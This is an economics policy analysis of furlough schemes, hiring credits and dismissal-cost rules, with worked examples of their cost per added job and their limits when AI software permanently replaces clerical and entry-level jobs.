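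The gross cost also overstates the loss to public finances. Of the £70 billion Britain spent, £15.4 billion came back in income tax and social security contributions, and the government saved about £8.2 billion in benefits. Counting the tax on the extra output as well, HM Treasury and HMRC put the final cost at £25 billion.

They also estimate a net benefit to society of £50 billion. They treat most of the grant money as a transfer between citizens rather than a cost, and they assume that people who would have lost their jobs would have taken a long time to find new ones. They also compare the scheme with no scheme at all. They do not calculate whether a tighter scheme would have saved as many jobs for less money, which is the harder question for a government.

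### Fraud and unneeded claims

The British government's best estimate is that it lost 5.1 per cent of the money, or £3.5 billion, to fraud and error, though the loss could have been anywhere from £2.0 billion to £5.4 billion. The most common problem was employers claiming for people who were in fact working, which Giupponi and Landais also looked for in Italy after 2008. It was worst before July 2020, when furloughed employees were not allowed to do any work, so even asking one to answer a few emails broke the rules. Britain then let people return part-time and claimed hours became more accurate, though the more complicated forms led to other mistakes. HMRC blocked more than 22,000 suspicious claims worth £115 million before payment. By March 2023 it had recovered about £775 million, and employers had voluntarily returned over £1 billion more.

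Estimates of deadweight vary much more, because they depend on the definition. HM Treasury and HMRC put it at 4.7 per cent of spending, or £3.3 billion. They count an employer's claims as deadweight only if its turnover did not fall and it would have neither closed nor made extra redundancies without the scheme. So they exclude the claims of a restaurant that lost a tenth of its sales but would have kept all its staff anyway. But HM Treasury and HMRC also estimate that the scheme saved about 4 million of the 11.7 million jobs it supported. Deadweight could therefore be well over half under the usual definition, which counts support for jobs that would have survived anyway. They fairly reply that many of the other workers would have lost hours or pay, but that is an argument for income support, not evidence that the scheme saved jobs.

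Australia's test of need had a different weakness, because a firm could qualify by forecasting a fall in sales. Sales at JobKeeper firms fell by an average of 14.8 per cent in the September quarter of 2020, less than half the fall that most firms needed to qualify (The New Daily, 2021). Some forecasts were honest but too gloomy; in March 2020 official modelling suggested that 150,000 Australians might die. Firms need money before their accounts are ready, so a government could still let them qualify on a forecast, then check actual sales after three months and stop or reclaim the payments if sales had not fallen enough. Britain considered restricting its scheme to the hardest-hit sectors but decided against it, partly because its data on turnover were poor.

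### Ending the support

Britain reduced its support in steps. For a worker on £28,000 a year who did no work, the employer paid nothing through July 2020, about £197 a month in August, £430 in September and £664 in October, about a quarter of the worker's normal cost. The government restored most of the support in November, when infections rose again, then reduced it in steps again in summer 2021 before closing the scheme on 30 September.

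HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that each percentage point added to the employer's share of the wage cut the number of jobs on furlough by 3 per cent. Their analysis does not show how many of those workers went back to work and how many lost their jobs. When the employer's share rose in July 2021, 24 per cent of the employers who knew about the change brought staff back and 2 per cent made furloughed staff redundant, but the economy was reopening by then. In autumn 2020, when it was not reopening, redundancies climbed to 14.5 per 1,000 employees, higher than in the 2008 recession. The rise in the employer's share probably contributed, although many employers had also expected the scheme to end that October.

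From July 2020 until the scheme closed, employers could also bring people back for part of the week and claim for the hours they didn't work. Of those who went on part-time furlough in the first four months, only 6 per cent were off their employer's payroll by October 2020. Employers presumably chose this option for the people they most wanted back, so the figure is a poor guide to how other furloughed workers fared.

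About 1.2 million people were still on furlough when the scheme closed. Unemployment fell by 79,000 over the next three months, although forecasters had feared a jump. By June 2022, 83 per cent of people who had ever been on furlough were on a payroll, and 54 per cent still had the job they had been furloughed from. Of those who were on furlough when the scheme closed, 14 per cent were not on any payroll nine months later, compared with 6.9 per cent of employees who had never been on furlough, a difference of about 83,000 people.

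The timing of the scheme's closure helped. In the last quarter of 2021 British employers had 4.1 vacancies for every 100 employees, against 2.7 in 2019, so furloughed workers whose jobs disappeared had many others to apply for. A scheme that closes when the labour market is weak is likely to have a worse result.

Australian evidence casts some doubt on the value of keeping workers tied to their old employer. By March 2023, two years after JobKeeper ended, 45 per cent of the 3.5 million jobs it had covered no longer existed or had a different person in them, according to HR Career's *JobKeeper seen to tether*, which reports work by the e61 Institute, an Australian research centre. Workers outside the scheme had stayed in their jobs at about the same rate. JobKeeper firms were in more trouble to begin with, so a similar rate may still mean the scheme helped. According to The Canberra Times,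 the institute's researchers conclude that the scheme's benefits shrank after the first few months and that it then held down wages and productivity.

American employers kept many of their links with workers without a furlough. The American unemployment rate rose from 3.5 to 14.7 per cent between February and April 2020, while the German rate rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent by August. But Herzog-Stein and colleagues show that most of the American layoffs were temporary, and unemployment fell quickly as employers called people back. When employers and workers both expect the work to return, a dismissal with generous unemployment benefits can do much of what a furlough does.

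### Movement between sectors

Spain is a good place to study the drawbacks of keeping workers where they are, because the financial crisis and the pandemic each hit a few sectors much harder than others. Díaz, Dolado and colleagues compare the two in *Labour Market Reallocation Effects of COVID-19 Policies in Spain*. They find that far fewer workers changed sector in the pandemic, which they attribute to firms now being able to use ERTE, the Spanish furlough scheme.

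They find that ERTE kept unemployment steadier, because people in the worst-hit sectors stayed with their employers, and that it slowed their move to other sectors. It also made both output and the number of people actually at work more volatile, because the subsidy replaces some of the labour hoarding that firms would have done anyway. A hotel expecting guests in a few months might have kept its staff on at its own expense and had them repaint the rooms, but with the subsidy it sends them home and the state pays.

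Slower movement of workers matters mainly if demand for their old jobs never returns. British evidence suggests that furlough slowed movement, but only a little. Between March 2020 and September 2021, productive firms grew faster than unproductive ones by 4 percentage points among firms that used furlough and by 8 among those that did not. Aiyar and Dao report what they call preliminary results for several OECD countries in the years after the 2008 crisis. Where labour was already badly allocated across sectors, heavier use of job retention schemes went with worsening allocation. Where it was fairly well allocated, heavier use went with no deterioration and even some improvement.

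### Italy and Türkiye ban dismissals

Italy came closest to testing a subsidy and a dismissal restriction together. In March 2020 one government decree opened short-time work to almost all employers, waived the usual charge, and banned dismissals for economic reasons. The ban lasted until the end of June 2021 for most of manufacturing and construction, and until the end of October for most other firms. Firms that were closing down could still dismiss people, and any firm could agree voluntary departures with the unions or dismiss people for misconduct.

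The dismissal ban and the subsidy reinforce each other. With only the ban, restaurants would have had no income and a full wage bill, and many would have gone bankrupt. Even a free subsidy would not, on its own, have stopped employers from dismissing staff they never expected to need again.

The number of permanent employees in Italy rose by about 90,000 in 2020, according to Istat, the national statistics office, while the number on fixed-term contracts fell by about 390,000, or 13 per cent. The ban on dismissals did not stop employers from letting fixed-term contracts run out. Firms had done the same after 2008, when Italy had short-time work but no general ban, so the ban does not explain the whole pattern.

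It is hard to say how many jobs the ban itself saved. The ban and the subsidy began at the same time and covered nearly everyone, so no group of firms had one without the other. The subsidy also made the ban largely unnecessary, because few employers want to pay severance to dismiss an idle worker who costs almost nothing to keep. Germany had a subsidy that was free to employers and no ban, and its unemployment rate rose by only 0.6 points, which suggests that the subsidy accounted for most of the jobs saved in Italy. The ban mattered most for firms that wanted to cut jobs permanently, and it delayed those cuts at public expense.

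The dismissal ban ended four months earlier for factories than for most service firms, but comparing the two groups would not isolate the ban's effect. Factories had also recovered sooner, and firms that went on drawing the free subsidy still could not dismiss anyone while they used it. A government that wanted to learn which instrument works would have to lift the ban in some firms and leave the subsidy rules alone.

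Türkiye's ban on dismissals ran from April 2020 to the end of June 2021. It let employers put workers on unpaid leave without their consent, and the state paid those workers a daily allowance of about half the net minimum wage. Formally, nobody lost a job for economic reasons, but workers bore much of the cost through lost income. A government considering a ban should therefore also consider who will pay workers while it lasts.

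### Jobs that were waiting

In April and May 2020, 84 per cent of British jobs in hotels and restaurants were on furlough. The government had closed these businesses by law, and everyone knew they would reopen when the rules changed, though not when that would be. When they reopened, owners could not find enough staff, and by the end of 2021 the sector had 7.9 vacancies per 100 employees, twice the 2019 level. In finance and insurance, only 6 per cent of jobs were on furlough in those two months, because most of the work could be done from home. The pandemic schemes were therefore little tested on the kind of office job that AI is most likely to take over.

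The British rules would also have worked badly for such a job. HM Treasury and HMRC note that employers could furlough people even if they expected to make them redundant later. In case B, an employer could have installed the software, put the worker on furlough and had the state pay most of her wage. Once the employer had to pay a quarter of her normal cost, it would have had good reason to dismiss her, because she had no work to return to.

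There would also be no reopening to bring the spending down. The British scheme cost about £10 billion a month at its peak, and the bill fell quickly because people went back to work. If everyone on furlough at the peak had lost their work permanently, keeping them on it would have cost about £120 billion a year.

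## Designing a hiring credit that adds jobs

Of the three policies, only a hiring credit helps a worker in case B find a new employer, or a graduate whom nobody is recruiting find a first one. But firms hire constantly without any subsidy, so most of the design choices are about how to avoid paying for those hires. As with a furlough, the cost per added job is the payment per worker divided by the share of subsidized jobs that would not exist without the credit.

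A credit of 1,000 a month for a year costs 12,000 per hire. If one in four subsidized hires would not have happened without the credit, each added job costs 48,000. The state could have paid a full year's wages for someone earning 4,000 a month with the same money.

### Every hire, or only growth

Suppose 20 people leave a firm of 100 during a slump, and the firm plans to replace only 15 of them. With a credit of 12,000 for every hire, it replaces all 20 and claims 240,000. It ends the year with 100 workers instead of 95, so each of the five additional jobs costs 48,000.

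A net-growth credit pays only for headcount above a baseline. For example, a firm that had 100 workers last year might employ 95 this year without a credit and 100 with a credit of 12,000 per worker. With a baseline of 95, the firm would claim for five people, and each added job would cost 12,000. But the government can't know what the firm would have done without the credit. It knows only last year's headcount. If it set the baseline at 100, the firm would get nothing for the five extra hires and would probably not make them. A baseline of 90 would give the firm a reason to hire, but it would claim for ten people, so each added job would cost 24,000. In a slump, then, the baseline should be slightly below last year's headcount.

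The French hiring credit of 2009 covered every eligible hire. In *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2014) looked for the best rate of employment growth above which to pay the credit instead. They estimate that a threshold of −1 per cent would have created about four times as many jobs for the same money if as many firms had claimed. That is a big assumption, because firms claimed for only 47 per cent of eligible hires even under the simple French rules, and under a net-growth rule a firm often would not know until the end of the year whether it qualified.

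A net-growth credit is also easier to game, because the employer controls both headcounts that determine the payment. A company with two subsidiaries could move ten people from one to the other, report growth of ten in the second and claim 120,000 without employing anyone new. It could also put its contractors on the payroll, split full-time posts in two, or lay off staff shortly before the baseline date and rehire them afterwards. To prevent this, a government can count hours instead of heads, treat all companies with the same owner as one, and use a baseline from before the announcement. Each extra rule lengthens the form, and small firms are the most likely to give up on it.

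Neumark and Grijalva, in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, compared job growth across American states that did and did not adopt credits around the recession of 2008–09. Three kinds seem to have worked: credits for hiring unemployed people, credits that states could reclaim if a firm missed its job-creation goal, and refundable credits, which pay out even if the firm owes no tax. Refundability matters in a slump because many firms have no profits to tax. Other credits failed, and the San Francisco Fed's *State Hiring Credits and Recent Job Growth* reports that some of them increased hiring without increasing employment, as one would expect if firms were claiming for normal turnover. States that adopt credits may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of similar firms.

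### Whom to target

Restricting a credit to people who have trouble finding work should cut deadweight, because firms would rarely have hired them without it. The American Work Opportunity Tax Credit was targeted this way until it lapsed at the end of 2025. It paid up to 40 per cent of first-year wages and subsidised over two million hires a year.

Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver tested the Work Opportunity Tax Credit using linked records from Wisconsin in *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (2026). They compared people just inside and just outside the age limits for eligibility, and looked at what happened when the government widened eligibility or the cost of taking part changed. They found no effect on hiring, earnings or retention, and their estimates are precise enough that any benefit they missed is probably small. They estimate that 97 per cent of the subsidised hires would have happened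 anyway (Maxwell School, *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Help Workers?*, 2026). At that rate, a $2,400 credit costs $80,000 per added hire (2,400 ÷ 0.03).

The credit seems to have failed because the person choosing whom to hire often didn't know which applicants qualified. In a survey of 170 companies that used it, fewer than one in five asked about eligibility on job applications, according to Wisconsin Watch. Even when companies asked, the human resources office might not pass the answer on to the person hiring. Employers also feared lawsuits if they seemed to choose people for the characteristics that made them eligible. A government could reduce both problems by having the public employment service refer candidates it has already confirmed are eligible.

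Britain's newest schemes target young people by how long they have been on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In *Take a chance on me*, Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues (2026) estimate what these schemes and a tax cut for all workers under 25 would each achieve.

| | What the employer gets | Cost a year | Added jobs | Cost per added job-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Jobs Grant | £3,000 for hiring someone aged 18 to 24 after six months on the benefit | £60 million | 2,800 | £37,000 |
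| Jobs Guarantee | Six months' wages, at 25 hours a week, for someone aged 18 to 24 after 18 months on the benefit | £330 million | 17,500 | £38,000 |
| No employer social contributions for under-25s | Lower cost for every young employee | £5.1 billion | 38,000 | £132,000 |

The tax cut is expensive because nearly all of it subsidises young people whom firms already employ. The Youth Jobs Grant avoids that, but 57 per cent of young jobseekers who have been on the benefit for six to twelve months find work within a year anyway. Cominetti and colleagues expect 86 per cent of the grants to be deadweight. The Jobs Guarantee covers people who have been out of work for longer and are less likely to find a job unaided.

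The Jobs Guarantee figure is much less certain than it looks in the table. It assumes deadweight of 42 per cent, the midpoint of a range from zero to 83 per cent. The upper limit comes from Kickstart, a similar British scheme that provided 163,000 six-month placements between 2020 and 2022. If the Jobs Guarantee had the same deadweight as Kickstart, it would add about 5,100 jobs a year at roughly £129,000 per job-year, about the same as the tax cut.

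These are gross costs. When someone aged 21 to 24 moves from Universal Credit into a job of 25 hours a week at the minimum wage, the government gains about £6,400 a year in taxes and saved benefits. That would cover about a sixth of the cost of a job added by either targeted scheme.

### The French credit of 2009

France's credit provides the best evidence that a hiring subsidy can add jobs cheaply. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, compared firms with 6 to 10 full-time-equivalent employees, which qualified, with firms of 10 to 14, which did not. Before 2009, employment growth was lower at the smaller firms by a constant margin, but in 2009 it became higher. After adjusting for differences in industry, region and workforce, the paper estimates that the credit raised employment growth by 0.8 percentage points.

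This average includes firms that never claimed the credit. About 28 per cent of the eligible firms in the comparison claimed it, so if it had no effect on the others, claimants grew by about 3 percentage points more than they would have without it. For firms of eight people, that is roughly one extra worker for every four or five claimants.

Several checks support the result. Hiring began to rise three months after the credit started, and the gains were in low-wage jobs, the only ones that qualified. Total hours rose in line with employment, so firms did not cut existing workers' hours to make room for subsidised hires. Wages did not rise. A second method, which compared local industries that employed many low-wage workers from 2006 to 2008 with those that employed few, gave similar results. The gross cost per added job was about a quarter of the average annual wage, and savings on benefits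 reduced the net cost to about zero.

The slump helped the credit add jobs. The credit was worth most to firms hiring at or near the minimum wage, where many people were looking for work. According to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, these firms don't need to outbid each other for staff, so the whole subsidy goes towards lowering the cost of labour. Cahuc and colleagues found that the credit added more jobs in areas where recruiting was easier. When applicants are scarce, a subsidised firm mostly hires people whom another firm would have taken, and the competition pushes up pay.

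### How large, how long and how much notice

The French credit was small, at most 2,400 euros over a year, and it came as a surprise. The president announced it on 4 December 2008 for hires from that day, and it had not been on a newspaper's list of expected measures a week earlier.

If employers see a credit coming, they postpone hires until it starts, and the state then pays for jobs it has only delayed. Legislatures rarely act in secret, so this is hard to avoid. *A Federal Tax Plan Would Cut the Cost of Hiring in D.C* (Brown, November 2026) reported an American proposal to give small businesses payroll tax breaks for expanding, which gave any owner planning to hire that winter a reason to wait. Backdating a credit to the day of its announcement removes that reason, but only if firms trust the government to do it.

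Cahuc and colleagues fitted a model of the labour market to their results and used it to simulate other designs. In the simulations, a permanent credit costs four times as much per added job as a surprise one-year credit, even if it covers only a small group of firms. A firm that can claim 12,000 for a hire this year loses the full amount by waiting until next year if the credit is about to end. With a permanent credit, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so the credit matters only because it makes the job cheaper over its whole life, by 200 a month for someone who stays five years.

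A permanent credit for all firms is even more expensive. It makes jobs permanently easier to find, so workers can hold out for higher pay, which in the model roughly doubles the cost per added job. A credit that starts automatically in every recession has similar drawbacks because employers learn to expect it. Even so, 99 of the 147 American state hiring credits recorded between 1970 and 2012 were permanent.

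### Preventing dismissals made to collect the credit

A large credit can make it profitable to replace existing employees with new hires. If finding and training a successor costs 8,000 and the credit pays 12,000, a firm that can dismiss freely gains 4,000 from each replacement. A hundred replacements would cost the state 1.2 million and add no jobs.

France refused the credit to firms that had dismissed anyone from the same job for economic reasons in the previous six months, and to firms rehiring someone they had dismissed in that period. Cahuc and colleagues found no increase in layoffs. The rule may be part of the reason, but 2,400 euros was also probably too little to make it worth replacing existing workers with subsidised ones. With a subsidy of 12,000 euros, firms would look harder for ways round the rule. The easiest is to let a fixed-term contract expire and hire a subsidised replacement,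 so the rule should cover expired contracts too.

Governments can also require employers to repay part of the subsidy if they dismiss the worker within a follow-up period. One German scheme did this, and its estimated deadweight was only 20 to 30 per cent, according to Cominetti and colleagues. The scheme served needy jobseekers, which may partly explain the low figure.

Paying late has a similar effect and avoids having to collect repayments. Britain's Youth Contract of 2012 to 2015 paid employers in full only after a young recruit had worked at least 30 hours a week for 26 weeks. Even so, 76 per cent of payments went to employers who said the job would have existed anyway, so late payment is not enough on its own. The new Youth Jobs Grant seems likely to pay its last instalment in the third month, which would let a firm collect £3,000 for employing someone for three months. Cominetti and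 colleagues recommend holding back part of the money for six months. Small firms may need some of it sooner, and the Youth Contract let them draw part of the payment after eight weeks.

### Effects that outlast the subsidy

Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers pay on workers aged 26 or under from 31 to 15 per cent and kept it there for eight years. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, compared these workers with slightly older ones and found that employment among the young rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, while their take-home pay did not change relative to their older colleagues'. Firms with many young workers saved the most tax, and their employment, investment, sales and profits all grew. Growth seems to have been stronger at firms that had trouble borrowing.

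Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies*, found that two years after the tax returned to its normal rate, employment at the formerly subsidised ages was still as high as at its peak. Many people who had passed the age limit also kept their jobs. The cut had not raised young workers' relative pay, so they had no such gain to lose when it ended. As a possible explanation, Saez and colleagues point out that job adverts discriminated less against young people during the tax cut and did not return to their old pattern afterwards. Employers may have found that young recruits were better than they had assumed.

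*Female-Targeted Hiring Subsidies, Firm Learning, and Women's Employment* (Distefano, Incoronato and Raute, 2026) examines a temporary Italian payroll tax cut for hiring women who were out of work. Firms that used it went on hiring more women with career breaks, including mothers, which fits the idea that the firms had been unsure how productive these women would be.

These lasting effects lower the cost per job-year, because the job continues after the state stops paying. Cominetti and colleagues still doubt that the effects would make a general tax cut for the young cheaper than a targeted scheme. The effects also depend on employers having misjudged the workers concerned. An employer that has correctly calculated that software is cheaper than a clerk will not change its mind after employing a subsidised clerk for a year.

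In Sweden, most of the extra employment came from fewer young people leaving or losing their jobs, not from more hiring. Today's shortfall in exposed occupations is in hiring, so the Swedish result may not carry over.

### Jobs taken from someone else

The main objection to hiring credits is that they can displace jobs at other firms. A subsidised firm may undercut its competitors or recruit workers they needed. If half of the added jobs in the first example replaced jobs at other firms, the cost per net job added would be 96,000 instead of 48,000.

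To test whether France's hiring credit took jobs from firms that could not claim it, Cahuc and colleagues looked at firms slightly too large to qualify. These firms did no worse in local labour markets with many subsidised hires than in markets with few. Only a small fraction of all French hires qualified, so the result is reassuring only about a small scheme. For a larger scheme there is only the model, in which extending the credit to all firms for a year raises its cost slightly, as long as unemployment is high and wages stay fixed.

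Displacement can also happen inside a single firm. British employers can use the Jobs Guarantee to fill posts that were already vacant, and the person who would have got the job then stays out of work. Cominetti and colleagues warn that this does most harm in a weak labour market, where the person passed over has few alternatives. The French credit, which led firms to create extra posts, added more jobs where applicants were plentiful. The effect of a weak labour market therefore depends on whether the subsidy creates a post or only changes who fills it. The British government could insist on new posts, as it did for Kickstart and the earlier Future Jobs Fund, but it didn't monitor either scheme to see whether the jobs were really new.

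A second reply is that changing who gets a job can be worth paying for. Long unemployment early in life lowers earnings for decades, so a job may do more for someone who has been out of work for 18 months than for an applicant who would soon have found another. This argument weakens if many sectors are cutting jobs at once, because the person passed over may then be out of work just as long.

### When the alternative is software

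A credit changes an employer's decision only if it exceeds the saving from automation. In case B, it does not exceed the 3,000 a month that software saves. The saving varies more from job to job for entrants.

A trainee technician does work worth 2,800 a month in her first year, so a credit of 200 a month is enough.

A junior accountant is a closer case. Software drafts the accounts, and she checks them and deals with clients. Her work is worth 1,800 a month in the first year and 3,600 after that. The firm loses 14,400 in the first year and needs two more years to recover it at 600 a month. If she leaves sooner, her next employer benefits from the training. This is the best argument for a credit in a highly automated economy, because a firm that can't be sure of keeping its juniors will train too few of them.

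Software does all of a data-entry clerk's work for 500 a month, 2,500 less than it costs to employ her. That gap never closes, because nothing she could learn would make her worth more in that job.

The American and British proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in what they would add to this calculation.

| Proposal | Backer | What the employer would get | Worth per month in the first year, for a recruit costing 3,000 |
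|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Jobs Grant | UK government | £3,000 per hire | 250 |
| SKILL Act | Congressman Sam Liccardo | $2,500 for each student who completes training the employer supports, and $2,500 more for hiring a graduate | 208 for the hire |
| WAGES Act | Senator Todd Young and Congressman Nathaniel Moran | Half of apprentices' wages and of programme costs | 1,500 |
| Redeployment tax credit | Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser | Up to half of first-year wages and 75 per cent of training costs | Up to 1,500 |

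The first two would cover the trainee technician but not the accountant. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) reports that the SKILL Act would provide $500 million a year, enough for 100,000 people if employers hired every graduate they helped to train. *Young, Moran Introduce Legislation to Promote and Expand Apprenticeship Programs* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, describes the WAGES Act, which would cover the accountant if her firm ran a registered apprenticeship. WeVote Project's *WAGES Act of 2026* gives the Act's rate as 50 per cent.

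Sperling's proposal targets automation most directly. According to Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*, employers would have to return the money if they broke their commitments to workers, and the funding could come from a corporate surtax, a tax on AI use or computing power, or an end to immediate tax write-offs for automation equipment. Even this credit would not save the job in case B, because it would cover half of the 4,000 wage, or 2,000, and the gap is 3,000. It could help the worker move to an employer that still needs people.

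Researchers at the US Federal Reserve have proposed taxing profits from automation and subsidising companies that expand the tasks they need entry-level workers for, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, the AI Workforce Training Act would give companies 30 per cent of the cost of teaching their existing employees to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to MeriTalk. That would help those employees but give companies no reason to recruit anyone.

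All of these credits have limits. If software improves and the accountant's first-year work is worth 1,400 a month instead of 1,800, a credit of 1,500 no longer covers the gap of 1,600. The gap may already be too large in the jobs that most need support. In testimony to a US Senate committee in 2026, Heck described "gateway" jobs, such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service agent, from which people move up to better-paid work. Much of this work is routine and easy to automate. Heck also warned that a gateway job can survive while AI takes over the tasks people used to learn from. A credit for the post alone would not prevent that, so the state would also have to pay for supervision and training, which are much harder to check than a payroll record.

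A government facing persistent automation would also need a credit that lasts, and the French credit was cheap partly because it was a one-year surprise. Multiplying the French gross cost by the model's factor of four gives about one year's average wage per added job, or about two years' if the credit covers all firms and pay adjusts. Pay might not rise much when unemployment is high, so the lower figure is more plausible in a wave of automation that hits many sectors.

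Palagashvili, who also submitted Senate testimony, points out that AI may not be the main cause of weak entry-level hiring. If the cause is an ordinary slump, a one-year credit on the French model is the right response. A government unsure of the cause could start with that credit, limit it to smaller firms so that slightly larger ones provide a comparison, and see whether junior hiring holds up after the credit ends.

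## Setting the cost of dismissal

A hiring credit lowers the cost of hiring a worker, while a dismissal restriction raises it. When automation is fast, the restriction may protect existing workers for only a few months, while the higher cost of hiring makes it harder for people without jobs to find one.

### What the employer pays, and who receives it

| Form | What the employer must do | Who receives the money |
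|---|---|---|
| Notice | Keep the worker on for a set period after telling her | The worker, as wages; the employer still gets her work, if there is any |
| Severance pay | Pay a sum that usually grows with years of service | The worker |
| Required reasons | Justify the dismissal to a court if she challenges it | The worker if she wins, and the lawyers either way |
| Consultation on mass dismissals | Consult a third party or get permission, and wait | Workers, as wages during the wait |
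| Reinstatement | Take back a worker it dismissed unlawfully, usually with back pay | The worker |
| Layoff tax | Pay a charge for each dismissal | The state |

Notice probably does the most for a worker whose job will not come back. Georgieff cites Swedish research in which people with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more afterwards, partly because they searched more effectively before they became unemployed. Notice also costs the firm less when there is still work to do. A month's notice costs 2,000 in case A, where the worker still has half her tasks, and 3,000 in case B.

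Severance pay depends heavily on length of service. Across the OECD, notice and severance together average about 1.1 months' pay after nine months in a job, 2.4 after four years and 6.5 after twenty.

An employer can't know the cost of a dismissal in advance when the law requires a reason and allows reinstatement. Until 2012, an Italian firm with more than 15 employees that lost an unfair dismissal case had to take the worker back and pay her lost earnings. If she preferred money to reinstatement, the firm could owe up to 36 months' pay, even after short service, according to *Does Weaker Employment Protection Lower the Cost of Job Loss?* (Francesconi and Sonedda, 2024). Tribunals heard only about 3,000 such cases in a typical year, but a firm that saw a one-in-four chance of losing would have faced an expected cost of up to 36,000 for a worker paid 4,000 a month. The Fornero reform of 2012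 made reinstatement rare and cut the maximum to 24 months' pay.

Mass dismissal rules mainly delay dismissals. Employers must wait on average 21 days longer before giving notice than for an individual dismissal, which in case B costs the firm about 2,100 per worker in lost savings. In a third of OECD countries, the threshold for these rules is ten or fewer dismissals a month. Where the threshold is higher, a firm can stay below it by spreading dismissals over several months, unless the law counts dismissals over a longer period.

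### The OECD's 2026 indicators

The OECD scores the strictness of each country's dismissal rules from 0 to 6, giving equal weight to procedure, to notice and severance, to the definition of unfair dismissal, and to enforcement. The 2026 edition covers the law as of 1 January 2025. All the English-speaking countries are in the less strict half, and eight of the ten countries with the strictest rules on individual dismissal are in the EU.

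Between 2019 and 2025 almost no country made it much easier to dismiss permanent staff, though many had in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The overall strictness score rose substantially in Austria, New Zealand and Portugal and fell substantially only in Greece, which replaced reinstatement with a scale of compensation. Most changes concerned temporary contracts, which many countries restricted.

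However, a score is a poor guide to what a dismissal costs. The United States has some of the loosest rules, and most workers there have few legal grounds for a claim, but it scores highly on enforcement because they have years to file one. The indicators also leave out how long courts take. To predict how employers will react, an adviser needs an estimate in money, which the calculations below use.

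### When wages cancel out severance pay

Severance pay moves money from the firm to the worker, so in principle they can offset it by agreeing a lower wage. Edward Lazear set out this argument in 1990. Suppose the law requires 9,600 in severance and a job will last four years. The firm can offer 200 a month less, which saves it 9,600 over the 48 months, and pay that sum to the worker when she leaves. Ignoring interest, the severance rule leaves both sides as well off as before and gives the firm no reason to hire fewer people.

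A firm and a worker can also undo the law's effect on the dismissal itself. Suppose keeping a worker through a slump would lose the firm 5,000, but the law makes it pay 9,600 to dismiss her. The firm will keep her. But if she could find a similar job quickly and would lose only 2,000 by moving, both gain if she agrees to leave for 3,500. She then leaves, as she would have without the law.

This works only if wages can fall. A minimum wage or an industry-wide pay agreement, like those that cover almost all Italian employees, can prevent that. A worker with rent to pay may be unable to accept lower pay now in exchange for a payment in four years, and may doubt that the firm will still exist to make it. Lazear (1990) thought such obstacles mattered, and found signs in European data that severance requirements reduce employment, with existing workers more likely to keep their jobs and new workers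 less likely to be hired. Later work has given the employment result only mixed support. *Privately Optimal Severance Pay*, by Fella and Tyson (2013), may help explain why. In their model, workers dislike risk and contracts are incomplete, yet lower wages still largely offset a legal minimum for severance pay set well above what firms would choose, so the minimum has little effect on jobs.

The argument that workers accept lower pay in return for severance does not apply to dismissal taxes or legal fees, because that money goes to the state or to lawyers. It also does not apply to people hired before a new law. They have already agreed their wages, so higher severance is a gain for them at the firm's expense.

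### Fewer dismissals, fewer hires

If wages do not adjust, a dismissal cost discourages both dismissing and hiring, but not equally, because a firm pays the full amount when it dismisses someone, whereas after hiring someone it may not pay for years, or ever if she leaves first. Bentolila and Bertola (1990) modelled such a firm in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* and found that the cost reduced dismissals more than hiring and slightly raised the firm's average employment in the long run. They also argued that high dismissal costs, combined with slower and less certain growth and fewer people leaving their jobs, could explain some of the behaviour of European employment after the first oil shock.

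Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, reached a less favourable result by modelling the whole economy, including firms that open and close. In their model, a tax of one year's wages on each job a firm cuts reduced total employment by roughly 2.5 per cent. Workers stay too long in firms that no longer need them, so the economy produces less per worker and can support fewer jobs. A dismissal cost can therefore raise employment at an existing firm while lowering it across the economy.

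In both models, firms have good and bad years, so a worker kept through a bad year may be useful the following year. If software takes over the job permanently, the dismissal cost can only delay the dismissal.

### How long the dismissal waits

To see how long, suppose it is certain that software will take over a worker's job. It saves the firm s a month, and s keeps growing because the software keeps getting cheaper. Dismissing her costs F. If the firm waits another month, it gives up s. In return it earns a month's interest on F, worth rF, where r is the monthly interest rate. There is also a chance q that she leaves by her own choice during the month, and then the firm can automate without paying F at all. That chance is worth qF. So the firm waits while the saving is smaller than these two gains, and it dismisses her once

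s ≥ (r + q) × F

Suppose F is 24,000, which is six months' pay for a worker who costs 4,000 a month and slightly less than the OECD average after twenty years' service. If r is 0.5 per cent and q is 1 per cent, the firm automates once the saving reaches 360 a month. If the saving starts at zero and grows by 100 a month, it reaches that level after 3.6 months.

In case B the software saves 3,000 a month from the start, so the firm does not wait. The dismissal cost would have to exceed 200,000 (3,000 ÷ 0.015), or 50 months' pay, to make it wait. Even the Italian maximum before 2012 was lower.

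| Dismissal cost for a worker on 4,000 a month | Saving at which the firm automates | Delay if the saving grows by 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 (OECD average after four years) | 144 a month | 1.4 months |
| 24,000 (six months' pay) | 360 a month | 3.6 months |
| 144,000 (36 months' pay) | 2,160 a month | 21.6 months |

The formula treats F as fixed, but severance usually grows with service, which shortens the delay. Suppose the law requires one month's pay for each year worked. After six years the worker is owed 24,000, and each further month adds another 333. Waiting then saves the firm only 27 a month (360 − 333), so it dismisses her almost as soon as the software saves anything.

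The delay also depends on how likely workers are to leave. If q falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent because vacancies are scarce, the threshold falls from 360 to 240, since the worker is less likely to leave and save the firm the cost. Severance itself lowers q, because a worker who expects to lose her job would give up the money by resigning. Georgieff notes that letting people carry their entitlement to a new employer partly solves this. It would also weaken the delay, since the firm would no longer save the money when a worker left.

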